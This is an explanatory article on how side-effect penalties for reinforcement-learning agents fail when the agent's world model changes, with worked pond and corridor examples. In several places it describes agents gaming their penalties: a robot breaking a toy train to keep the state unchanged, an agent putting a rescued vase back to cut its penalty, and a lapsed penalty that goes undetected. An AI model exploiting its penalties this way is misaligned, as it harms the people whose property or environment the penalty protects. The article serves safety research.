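# Carrying side-effect penalties through changes in an agent's world model

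## What is a side-effect penalty written in terms of?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when its actions change something outside its task. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers tend to write rewards that describe little beyond the task, and an agent trained on such a reward is indifferent to everything it leaves out, so they add the penalty to account for some of what is missing.

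A side-effect penalty has to refer to the things it is meant to protect, and it can refer only to things that can be computed from the agent's model of the world. Agents may revise that model as they learn, or their developers may replace it. Something the penalty refers to can then split into several things, merge with others or disappear from the model, and the penalty may stop applying or protect the wrong thing. Research on this problem draws on work about side-effect penalties and work about what happens to an agent's goals when its way of describing the world changes.

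The usual example of a side effect is a broken vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Its designers could subtract reward for breaking the vase, which would protect the vase. But the robot could also damage other things in the room, such as electrical sockets and walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

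The robot here is the *agent*. The *state* is the condition of its surroundings at a given moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase still stands. The robot plans with a *world model*, an internal representation of the room that it uses to predict the result of each action. The variables and kinds of object in that model make up its *ontology*. One robot's ontology might consist of a floor grid, a box, a door and a vase, while another's might contain only patches of colour from a camera, and no vase. A *feature* is any quantity or yes/no property that a program can compute from a state of the model, such as the number of broken vases. A *protected variable* is a feature whose change the penalty should prevent. The *baseline* is the state against which the penalty measures change, in the simplest case the room as the robot found it.

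### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as its task reward minus a scaled measure of how far the new state deviates from a baseline state. If that measure is a weighted sum over protected variables, their expression becomes

$$R_t = r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \sum_i w_i \,\lvert f_i(s_{t+1}) - f_i(s'_{t+1}) \rvert$$

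Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $r$ is the task reward. The action leads to $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline for the same step. Each protected variable $f_i$ is a function from states of the world model to numbers. The weight $w_i$ sets how much one unit of change in that variable counts compared with the others, and $\beta$ sets how much the whole penalty counts compared with the task. Notation varies between papers. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote an early version as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ represents the task and $R$ the impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the penalty into baseline, deviation measure and scale, and judge that this form covers most proposals in the literature.

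In a small invented example, a robot earns 10 for delivering a box and loses 1 for every step. The designers protect two variables, the number of broken vases (weight 3) and the number of dirty rug tiles (weight 1). Both are zero at the baseline, and the penalty applies once for each change.

| Route | Steps | Task reward | Weighted change | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
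| Straight through the vase | 4 | 6 | 3 (one vase) | 0 | −6 |
| Across the rug | 5 | 5 | 1 (one tile) | 3 | 1 |
| Around both | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With no penalty, the robot goes straight through the vase. At β = 2 it dirties the rug, and once β exceeds 3 it goes the long way round. The designers have therefore judged separately that a vase is worth three tiles and that a clean tile is worth some number of extra steps. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require damage. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, and a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

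The baseline determines whether the robot is penalised only once. If the designers compare every state with the starting state and the vase breaks on the second of the four steps, then at β = 2 the robot receives a penalty of 6 on that step and on each of the two that follow, 18 in all. A starting-state baseline also penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) put a moving toy train in a simulated room and penalised a robot for any departure from the features of the starting state, including the train's location. The robot immediately broke the train, which kept its location the same.

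An *inaction* baseline avoids this by using the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing from the start, but it can give an agent an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase that will break when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and an agent that earns reward for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A *stepwise inaction* baseline removes that incentive by using the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it causes the change. However, this penalty misses delayed damage unless the agent also simulates both states forward, because a vase newly placed on the belt is still intact. Doing nothing can also be harmful,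 as Lindner and colleagues note with the case of an agent driving a car on a highway.

Under either inaction baseline, $s'_{t+1}$ is a state that never happens, so the agent's world model has to generate it, and the agent then has to evaluate every $f_i$ on the result. The penalty therefore depends on the model for both the prediction and the terms in which the prediction is expressed. Amodei and colleagues warned that such penalties may be very sensitive to how the agent represents the state. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the choice of representation and distance measure.

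Armstrong and Levinstein tried to make the definition of each variable matter less by proposing millions or billions of them, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They reasoned that a powerful system could hardly make a sweeping change without disturbing some of these variables. A variable could even be the signal on a particular wire from the exchange, and it wouldn't matter if the exchange vanished and the wire carried noise. This seems reasonable for detecting large changes, but it is little use for keeping one vase whole, where it matters a great deal what the variable refers to.

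### Where the weights come from

Few people could say offhand how many rug tiles a vase is worth, so researchers have tried to learn the penalty from human behaviour. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts with a robot that must push a box across a room as fast as possible. The robot's model includes everything it needs to do this quickly, but the designers overlooked the fact that pushing a box over a rug leaves the rug dirty. The best plan according to this model therefore runs over the rug.

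They compare several ways in which a person can supply the missing penalty:

- The robot picks situations and actions at random and asks for the exact penalty, or merely for approval. A disapproved action gets a fixed penalty.
- A person watches the robot, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action. The robot treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable.
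- A person demonstrates the whole task. Wherever the demonstration departs from the robot's own plan, the robot assumes that its plan does harm.

A regression model then generalises from these labels to situations the person never judged. In a simulated box-pushing task on a 15 × 15 grid, the state records the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box ($b$) and the type of surface it is on ($c$). The penalty for pushing the box is 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another and zero elsewhere. The regression uses only $b$ and $c$. Corrections needed few samples, and random queries and strict approval reduced the damage substantially with 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable because they provide no information about places the demonstrator never went.

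All of these methods depend on $c$. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the robot's state, because the task itself doesn't need it, the robot learned the penalty less well. It receives a label of 10 for one push and 0 for another that looks identical, so the regression can do no better than roughly average them. If a fifth of the sampled pushes crossed the worst surface and the rest crossed bare floor, every push would get a penalty of about 2. A detour of eight pushes would then get a penalty of 16 and a straight run of five over the rug would get 10, so the learned penalty would favour the rug. More feedback of the same kind would only make the average more precise.

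Other ways of learning have the same limit. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. The agent first plans as though it may not alter any feature it is unsure about. If no such plan exists, it asks a person which of those features it may change, but it can't ask about a feature that its model lacks.

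Shah and colleagues' robot asks no questions. It infers people's preferences from the state in which they left a room. If Alice has walked around the room for some time and a vase there is still whole, she probably cared about it. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^T f(s)$, and the inference fills in the weights $\theta$. The researchers wrote the features by hand: the number of broken vases, whether the robot stands on a carpet, and the location of each door. In one test they put the vase far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The weight on broken vases came out near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the goal, even though broken vases were one of its features. None of these methods supplies an $f_i$ that the designers left out of the state.

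### Penalties in recent work

Researchers still write penalties over named variables. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, train agents to acquire skills, meaning reusable routines such as picking up a particular tool, before the agents have any task. Each skill $z$ has a set of target variables $\mathcal{V}_z$ that it should control, and a change in any other state variable counts as a side effect. The agent learns the skill from the reward

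$$r_{\text{focused}}(z, h_t) = \Big[\sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}_z} r_i(z, h_t^i)\Big] - \lVert s_0 - s_t \rVert_{\lambda_{\mathcal{V}=0}}$$

The bracket rewards control of the target variables, and $h_t^i$ is the history of variable $i$ up to step $t$, including the agent's actions. The last term is a weighted Euclidean distance from the starting state, with the weights on the target variables set to zero. The designers set each of the other weights by dividing a single number, $\lambda$, by the largest distance between any two values of that variable. A variable that runs from 0 to $k$ gets the weight $\lambda/k$, so the penalty for changing any single variable is between 0 and $\lambda$, whatever the variable's units. Colaço Carr and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 for two of their learning algorithms and to 2 for a third.

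One of their simulated worlds, ForageWorld, has resources to collect and three plants that die if the agent walks over them. Its state has six variables: the agent's position, a count for each of two resources, and a yes/no variable for each plant. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is 10 for one dead plant and about 14, rather than 20, for two, because the formula takes a Euclidean length where the general form above takes a sum. Changes in position are penalized too, so a skill for collecting a resource ends with a walk back to the start. The penalty worked here. When Colaço Carr and colleagues gave agents a reward that ignored the plants, those with focused skills still completed the real task, which forbade trampling plants. Agents with other skills collected the reward but trampled plants. However, these are small grid worlds in which the researchers declared the plant variables in advance,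 and they hope to move beyond relying on pre-defined variables.

Some designers do without such a list. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compare what the agent could still reach or achieve from each state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures the losses an action causes across several value functions against a stepwise inaction baseline, then averages them.

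### Missing features, new surroundings and new ontologies

A penalty on broken vases can fail to protect a vase for quite different reasons, which call for different repairs.

The robot may never have represented what the penalty is meant to protect. In the example of the box and the rug, this happens when surface type is removed from the robot's model. Someone then has to add the variable or change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues' second proposal in the box-pushing paper is for a person to move the rug.

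A robot may also keep its model and move to a new environment. Saisubramanian and colleagues' overview describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The robot still had a working category for dust, but its new environment contained something its designers hadn't tested that category on. The natural fix is more testing and more data from homes where people sleep on the floor.

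The problem of carrying a penalty over arises when the ontology changes but the house does not. Suppose the robot's old model had a yes/no variable for the vase, and people answered questions for an afternoon until the penalty had the right weight. An update then replaces that model with one that predicts the movement of surfaces and fragments, and predicts it better. The vase is still on the floor, and the new model may well contain enough information to determine whether it is whole. But $f_1$ takes a state of the old model as input, and the new model produces no such states. Lindner and colleagues touch on this possibility when they discuss how finely a designer should divide the world into features. They observe that an advanced system might gain from changing its own representation, and that the designer would then have no control over how fine the features are.

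## How does a change of world model break a penalty?

If a new world model produces no states that $f_1$ can take as input, the agent's software still has to use some number in place of the penalty. Peter de Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis in 2011, when he proposed a way to translate a goal from one model to another. An invented example shows how much the number matters.

### A pond in two models

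An agent looks after land with a pond. Its old world model has a yes/no variable, "pond clean", and the designers subtract 20 from the agent's reward if the pond stops being clean. The agent then receives a better model, which has no such variable and describes the pond by its oxygen, nutrients and water level, each either high or low. In training, clean ponds always had high oxygen and low nutrients, and dirty ponds had the reverse. The water level varied in both.

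The pond is clean today, and the agent can follow one of two plans or do nothing. The fast plan earns 10 and raises the nutrient level but does not affect the oxygen or water level. The careful plan earns 7 and changes only the water level, which is harmless. Doing nothing earns 0.

| What happens to "pond clean" | Fast plan | Careful plan | Nothing | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing term returns zero | 10 | 7 | 0 | Fast plan |
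| It becomes "high oxygen" | 10 | 7 | 0 | Fast plan |
| It becomes "low nutrients" | 10 − 20 = −10 | 7 | 0 | Careful plan |
| Every new variable carries the weight of 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 7 − 20 = −13 | 0 | Nothing |

A term that returns zero and a term that now means "high oxygen" give the same scores here, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the agent choose among the plans in the table. The faults are still different. If the agent had another plan that used up the pond's oxygen, only the high-oxygen term would penalize it.

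If every new variable gets the same weight $w$, no value of $w$ makes the agent choose the careful plan. Each plan changes one variable, so the fast plan scores $10 - w$ and the careful plan scores $7 - w$. The fast plan always scores 3 more, so the agent follows it when $w < 10$ and does nothing when $w > 10$.

The training ponds don't show whether the fast plan leaves the pond clean, because none of them had both high oxygen and high nutrients. "Clean" was a label for features that happened to occur together. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes happiness similarly. Happy people today tend to smile, say in surveys that they are happy, and have certain chemicals in their brains, but someone could have some of these features without the others.

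### Armstrong's account of model change

Stuart Armstrong, the co-author of the low-impact proposal with its billions of variables, worked out in 2020 a formal description of how one imperfect model gives way to another. In his account a model is a triple

$$M = (F, E, Q)$$

where $F$ is a set of features, $E$ a set of environments and $Q$ a probability distribution. A feature consists of a label and a set of possible values. It may have no value in some situations (white light has no height) or several at once (white light has many frequencies). An environment is a combination of feature values that the model covers. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ would leave out speeds close to that of light. $Q$ gives the probability $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$ that the world is in one set of environments, given that it is in another.

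In this formalism, a variable's label does not determine its meaning. Temperature and the frequency of light are the same set, the positive numbers, and only $E$ and $Q$ can distinguish them. $E$ might allow light several frequencies at once but a room only one temperature. If $Q$ contains the gas laws, few quantities can take the place of temperature in them. The name "pond clean" in a program therefore does not identify the matching variable in a new model. Even if the new model had a variable with that name, somebody would have to check that it behaved like the old one.

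A new model $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$ *refines* the old one if two conditions hold. There must be a map $q$ from some of the new environments, $E^*_0 \subset E^*$, onto the old ones, so that every old environment has at least one counterpart. The new model must also do at least as well on the old model's own questions. To ask it such a question, one replaces each set of old environments with all the new environments that $q$ sends there:

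$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

$M^*$ is a refinement if $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$. Armstrong defines "good" only loosely, as some mixture of accuracy and simplicity.

The old pond model has two environments, clean and dirty, and the new one has eight. The map $q$ sends the two with high oxygen and low nutrients to "clean", and the two with low oxygen and high nutrients to "dirty". The other four, in which oxygen and nutrients are both high or both low, correspond to nothing in the old model. The careful plan leads to an environment that $q$ sends to "clean", but the fast plan leads to one of these four, where $q$ is undefined.

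Suppose now that $R$ is a reward, or a penalty, on the old environments. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a function $R^*$ on the new environments that agrees with it wherever $q$ applies:

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0$$

This condition classifies the four outcomes in the table. "High oxygen", "low nutrients", "both of these" and "at least one of these" are all refactorings. A term that returns zero is not a refactoring, because it gives no penalty for ponds that $q$ maps to "dirty". A weight of 20 on every variable is not one either, because it penalises a change of water level that left the pond clean. A program could detect either mistake by testing the new penalty on ponds with old labels. "High oxygen" would pass the same test, even though the agent still chooses the fast plan under it.

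Many refactorings are absurd, such as "high oxygen, except in ponds first seen after the update". Armstrong therefore asks for a *natural* refactoring, which roughly means a simple one. If $R$ has no unique natural refactoring, the change of model *splinters* $R$. He admits that this depends heavily on what counts as simple and on how closely two refactorings must agree, and he suggests measuring degrees of splintering rather than treating it as yes or no. The pond penalty splinters on any reasonable measure, because "high oxygen" and "low nutrients" are equally simple but their values for the fast plan differ by 20.

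Armstrong lists several types of refinement, most of which are much kinder to a penalty.

| Type | What changes | Armstrong's example | Effect on a penalty for "pond clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-improvement | Better predictions from the same features and environments | Using the sine of an angle, instead of the angle, to predict refraction | The agent can still compute it |
| Environment extension | The same features cover more environments | Moving from training to a wider test | The agent can compute it, but for ponds unlike those in training |
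| Natural extension | The old rule extends to the added environments | Newtonian mechanics, from the Earth to the solar system | As above, with a rule that gives some guidance |
| Non-independent feature extension | New features join the old ones | Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics | "Pond clean" stays, beside new variables |
| Independent feature extension | New features that have no bearing on the old ones | Adding rotation to planets that never collide | "Pond clean" stays, and the new variables don't affect it |
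| Feature refinement | New features improve the old predictions | From the ideal gas law to van der Waals' equations | "Pond clean" stays, and the agent predicts it better |
| Feature splintering | No single natural way to extend $q$ to all the new environments | Happiness and smiles coming apart | "Clean" has several readings |
| Reward splintering | No single natural extension of the reward | Any case in which the reward, treated as a feature, splinters | Several penalties fit, and they can favour different plans |

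The feature extensions and feature refinement all keep the old features. If designers could insist on updates of that kind, they would have nothing to translate. The pond update dropped "pond clean", so the designers have to find a replacement for it.

A model can also gain features without splintering anything. Armstrong borrows an example in which a factory sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. A reward for the number of cubes could count red things, smooth things or cube-shaped things, or take a weighted average of those counts. All of these give the same answer for this factory's objects. The reward splinters only when a furry red cube appears. The pond penalty would be equally safe if nutrients never rose without oxygen falling. But the agent's own plan raises nutrients without lowering oxygen, and the agent prefers that plan because it scores 3 more.

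A series of small updates can hide the problem. Suppose an early update replaces "pond clean" with oxygen alone, so that "high oxygen" is the only simple reading. A later update adds nutrients and water level but keeps oxygen, so "high oxygen" carries over unchanged. Neither update splinters the penalty, but the agent ends up following the fast plan. Armstrong points out that a chain of natural refactorings need not itself be natural, and he recommends comparing each new model with the original training environment instead of the previous model. To do this for the pond, the designers would need records they can describe in both sets of terms. A list of ponds labelled "clean" would not be enough without water samples.

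Updates can also merge variables. Suppose the penalty is 20 for losing "pond clean" and 2 for losing "pond full", and a smaller model replaces both variables with "pond in good order". When the pond is no longer in good order, the old penalty could have been 2, 20 or 22. No function can map the new environment back to a single old one, so this change isn't a refinement. Armstrong later replaced the map $q$ with a relation, which can link one new environment to several old ones, but the relation doesn't determine which of the three penalties applies.

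### Changes of detail and changes of context

Armstrong treats new surroundings and new features within one framework. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy master's thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have used one name for several problems of very different difficulty.

One class of changes in the thesis is changes of granularity, or level of detail. The easiest of these have *bridge laws*, which connect a term in one theory to a term in another, as in the molecular theory of heat. Others involve *multiple realizability*, in which one old category corresponds to many new ones. Pain is the standard example, since different brain states can all be pain. The hardest cases involve *incommensurability*, where two theories explain the same observations using concepts that have no logical connection to each other. Pärnpuu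 thinks that more data wouldn't be enough in these cases, and that the agent would need some understanding of both theories.

On the training ponds, a bridge law that calls a pond clean if it has high oxygen and low nutrients works perfectly well. Once the agent considers the fast plan, the case looks more like multiple realizability, because a pond may be clean in more than one chemical state. Further observations, such as whether the fish survive, might help.

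Another class covers changes of context, in which the level of detail stays the same but the setting grows, shrinks or acquires different social conventions. For a change of physical setting, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent evaluate its success under the old and new models and keep whichever does better. This may be reasonable when the test of success stays fixed, as with the goal of producing text that resembles human writing, but it is a bad test for a penalty. If success means total reward, an agent whose penalty has lapsed scores 10 with the fast plan and an agent whose penalty still works scores 7 with the careful one, so the comparison would select the model in which the penalty had failed. Pärnpuu does warn that a derailed evaluation can keep producing results.

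The thesis also discusses goals that rest on a mistake. Its example is a machine from an age that blamed disease on witches, with the goal of curing disease by eradicating them. A penalty could contain the same kind of error. If the designers had protected the pond against a curse, and the new model had no variable for curses, the penalty term would be correct to return zero. Returning zero for "pond clean" is a serious fault, but in both cases the software finds only that a variable is missing.

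### Why a lost penalty differs from a lost goal

Most writing on ontological crises concerns goals. The best-known thought experiment is in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for discussing AI safety. It begins with AIXI, an idealised agent with vast computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations. A variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Because every hypothesis is a list of atoms, the agent can count the diamond in any future it imagines.

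AIXI-atomic then sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, but it has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, itself built of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Arbital calls the resulting behaviour "not obvious", and adds that the agent acts exactly as if it cared only about carbon that is a fundamental ingredient of the universe.

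The reason that an improbable world can take over the agent's choices is a matter of simple algebra. Let an agent give probability $p$ to worlds with fundamental carbon, and let its utility be a constant $c$ in all other worlds. If action $a$ produces $D(a)$ diamonds in the worlds with fundamental carbon, its expected utility is

$$p\,D(a) + (1-p)\,c$$

The second term is the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the largest $D(a)$, even if $p$ is one in a billion.

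A penalty with the same defect has almost no influence, because the agent weighs it against a task reward that still works. Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to worlds where "pond clean" exists, the fast plan would certainly dirty the pond in those worlds, and the penalty is zero elsewhere. The fast plan is then worth $10 - 20p$ and the careful plan 7, so the agent follows the fast plan whenever $p$ is below 0.15. At $p = 0.001$ the fast plan is worth 9.98. The agent still pursues its task and loses only the penalty's restraint, whereas an agent whose goal had this defect would have no sensible aim.

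The reverse case supports this. If the task reward is lost and the penalty carries over as "low nutrients", the fast plan scores −20, while the careful plan and doing nothing both score 0. The agent then has no incentive to do the task, but it still avoids harming the pond.

Losing a goal is not necessarily safe. Pärnpuu reprints a 2011 table in which Armstrong ranked what might happen to an agent's utility function in an ontological crisis. He rated the danger as low if the utility is completely scrambled and the agent can't influence it, and as very high if the agent can. He gave the highest rating, "maximal", to a utility function with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change. A lapsed penalty is also hard to detect, because the agent goes on doing its job and the owner of the pond may notice only that the work now takes less time.

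The contrast between goals and penalties also depends on how the designers wrote the program. Some programs stop with an error when a variable is missing, and then the task stops too. A rule that permits a plan only if "pond clean" will be true afterwards would block every plan once the variable is gone, whereas a rule that subtracts 20 if "pond clean" becomes false would block none. The task reward may also refer to the old ontology, so an update can break both the reward and the penalty at once. The contrast is sharpest when the reward comes from outside the world model, for example from a person pressing a button, and the penalty comes from inside it.

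A comment below the Arbital article objects that the whole problem is an artefact of the diamond example, because nobody would define a real goal by writing it directly into a model of physics. The commenter says an agent would instead learn what a word refers to, and could use the same method to find the referent again under a new theory. This seems a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic, but it applies less to side-effect penalties, since designers still define many of those over variables they declared by hand. Relearning the word would also not resolve the pond example, because the old labels fit "high oxygen" and "low nutrients" equally well.

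Arbital treats part of the problem as a question of value. Once an agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon when it makes diamonds, and no discovery in physics will settle that. According to the article, the trouble is also likely to start long before an agent discovers new physics, since the agent might merely find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

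### Whitelisting

Whitelisting, which TurnTrout proposed in *Worrying about the Vase* in 2018, penalises every change except those people have approved, so it might seem safe against lapses of this kind. The agent divides what it sees into objects and gives each object a probability of belonging to each class, such as "vase" or "shards". When its action shifts probability from one class to another, it is penalised in proportion to the amount shifted, unless the change is on an approved list. The agent learns this list from examples of acceptable behaviour. Each approval covers only one direction of change, so the list can allow shards to become a vase without allowing a vase to become shards.

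TurnTrout compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisting agent in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Both earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and neither received an explicit penalty for breaking things. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent completed every world without a side effect. The classes stayed fixed throughout, which TurnTrout lists as an assumption of the method.

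The post gives an example of how a change of world model could break a whitelisting penalty. An agent's whitelist doesn't permit it to break a tiled floor into tiles. At first the agent represents the floor as one object, so taking it up changes that object's class from "floor" to "tiles", which moves a full unit of probability and incurs the full penalty. Later the agent comes to represent the floor as a collection of tiles. Each tile is now classed as a tile both before the agent lifts it and when it lies in a heap outside, so no probability moves between classes and the penalty is zero, although the whitelist is the same. Whitelisting forbids by default only changes of class in the agent's ontology, and in the new ontology taking up the floor isn't one.

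The opposite error is also possible. If a new ontology divides "door" into "open door" and "closed door", opening a door becomes a change of class that nobody has approved, and the agent may stay in its room. This matches the row of the pond table where every new variable carries the full weight. TurnTrout suggests letting the agent propose additions to the list, which would help with doors but not with the floor, because an agent has no reason to ask about a change that carries no penalty.

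A second version of whitelisting represents each object as a point in a learned space instead of assigning it a class. Similar objects should lie close together in this space. The agent stores each approved change as a pair of coordinates, and the penalty for a new change is its distance from the nearest approved one. This version would need just as much care after an update, because if the developers retrain the system that assigns the coordinates, the stored pairs may no longer correspond to the changes that people approved.

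### Planning models learned from data

Whitelisting at least begins with classes that its designers chose. In symbolic planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Its model describes the world in *fluents*, statements such as "the pond is clean" that actions can make true or false. People often used to write the model and the goal together, so they knew what the goal left out. In their 2022 position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warn that people lose this knowledge when a program learns the model from data.

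They describe six situations in which people may leave something important out of a goal. Three concern the model's vocabulary. A person may not know which fluents the model contains. They may know a fluent's name but misunderstand what it refers to, such as how small an object has to be for "small" to apply. Or the model may have no fluent for the damage they want to prevent. In the other three situations, people don't foresee a side effect in the real world, rely on a model that wrongly rules it out, or expect the planner to have common sense. When developers retrain the model and the fluents change, even someone who carefully studied the old vocabulary faces all three vocabulary problems again.

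Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models. A large vocabulary may include fluents for side effects that nobody thought to mention, and a planner could then try to change as few fluents as possible. Their earlier work tested this and related methods on examples such as a truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can do better by cleaning a few of the squares it has contaminated. But the researchers wrote that model by hand and included fluents for oil.

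With a learned vocabulary, the count depends on how the learning program happened to divide up the world. In the new pond model, the fast plan and the careful plan each change one variable, so they get the same count and the agent takes the faster one. If the program had instead learned five fluents for water level ("above 20 centimetres", "above 40 centimetres" and so on), a careful plan that lowered the water by a metre could change all five. The planner would then count this harmless plan as five times as disruptive as the fast plan, which raises the nutrients.

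## Can a penalty be translated by matching the structure of two models?

Two models of the same surroundings should behave alike even if they have no variables in common. If a state in the new model responds to the agent's actions much as a state in the old model did, and is associated with the same sensor readings, the two states probably describe the same situation. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes a procedure for translating goals based on this idea. The procedure can also translate penalties, but less reliably.

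An agent could avoid translation by valuing only its sensor readings, as AIXI does, since these remain available under every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the outside world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the readings that merely stand for those changes.

### De Blanc's method

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution. Both models must have the same actions and the same possible readings.

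The subscript 0 stands for the old model and 1 for the new one. The translation map $\phi$ is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new state. Each column gives the probabilities that its new state corresponds to each old state. If the row vector $U$ gives the values of the old states, $U\phi$ gives the values of the new ones. A second map goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.

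He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from names, $\phi$ should match them state for state, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. He expects a good match because both models describe the same reality.

De Blanc measures the match using *bisimulation*, an idea from computer science that means each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model using only the old one, someone can translate the current state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. This gives $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, which should be close to $T_1^x$. The old model should also predict the new model's sensor readings, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same should hold in the other direction.

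The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, summed over the columns of each matrix. It is zero if $q$ equals $p$, and infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $p$. A program then looks for the $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

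The last two terms follow de Blanc's prose. His printed formula has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in their place, but the matrix dimensions don't match. In his example, $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns and $A_0$ has three rows.

### The corridor experiment

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

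The search program started from random numbers, then made small changes and kept those that improved the match (hill-climbing). It found several local optima. The table gives the best $\phi$ from 10 runs, with each column of the matrix written as a row.

| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
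| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one. New cell 2 matches old cell 2, and new cell 4 matches old cell 3. The new middle cell splits almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The translated goal has a value of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which seems clearly right.

The even split arises because the divergence is infinite if a prediction gives the true result a probability of zero. Suppose $\phi$ matched the middle cell with old cell 2 alone, and $\phi^{-1}$ matched the two left-hand ends. If the agent moved left from the middle, the old model would predict the left end, but the agent would be in new cell 2, which the prediction had given a probability of zero. Under the split, the true result gets a probability of about 0.355. The method therefore tends to spread a state with no clean counterpart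 across several states.

De Blanc's remark that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information holds only at the ends of the corridor. Under his matrices, new cells 2 and 4 return to themselves with probability 0.715, and the middle cell does so with probability 0.276.

### A penalty in the corridor

Suppose the designers of the four-cell agent put a penalty of 5 on entering old cell 2 because a fragile object stood there. Multiplying $(0, 5, 0, 0)$ by $\phi$ gives $(0, 5, 2.515, 0, 0)$.

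| Penalty for entering new cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated with $\phi$ | 0 | 5 | 2.515 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct if the object is in new cell 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct if the object is in new cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent starts at the right-hand end, and a new task offers it a reward of 3 for entering the middle cell. It calculates a net gain of 3 − 2.515 = 0.485, so it enters. If the fragile object is there, the true result is 3 − 5 = −2. The agent can just as easily be too cautious. If the reward is 2 and the object is in new cell 2, the agent stays out of the middle cell because it expects to lose 0.515, although entering would do no harm.

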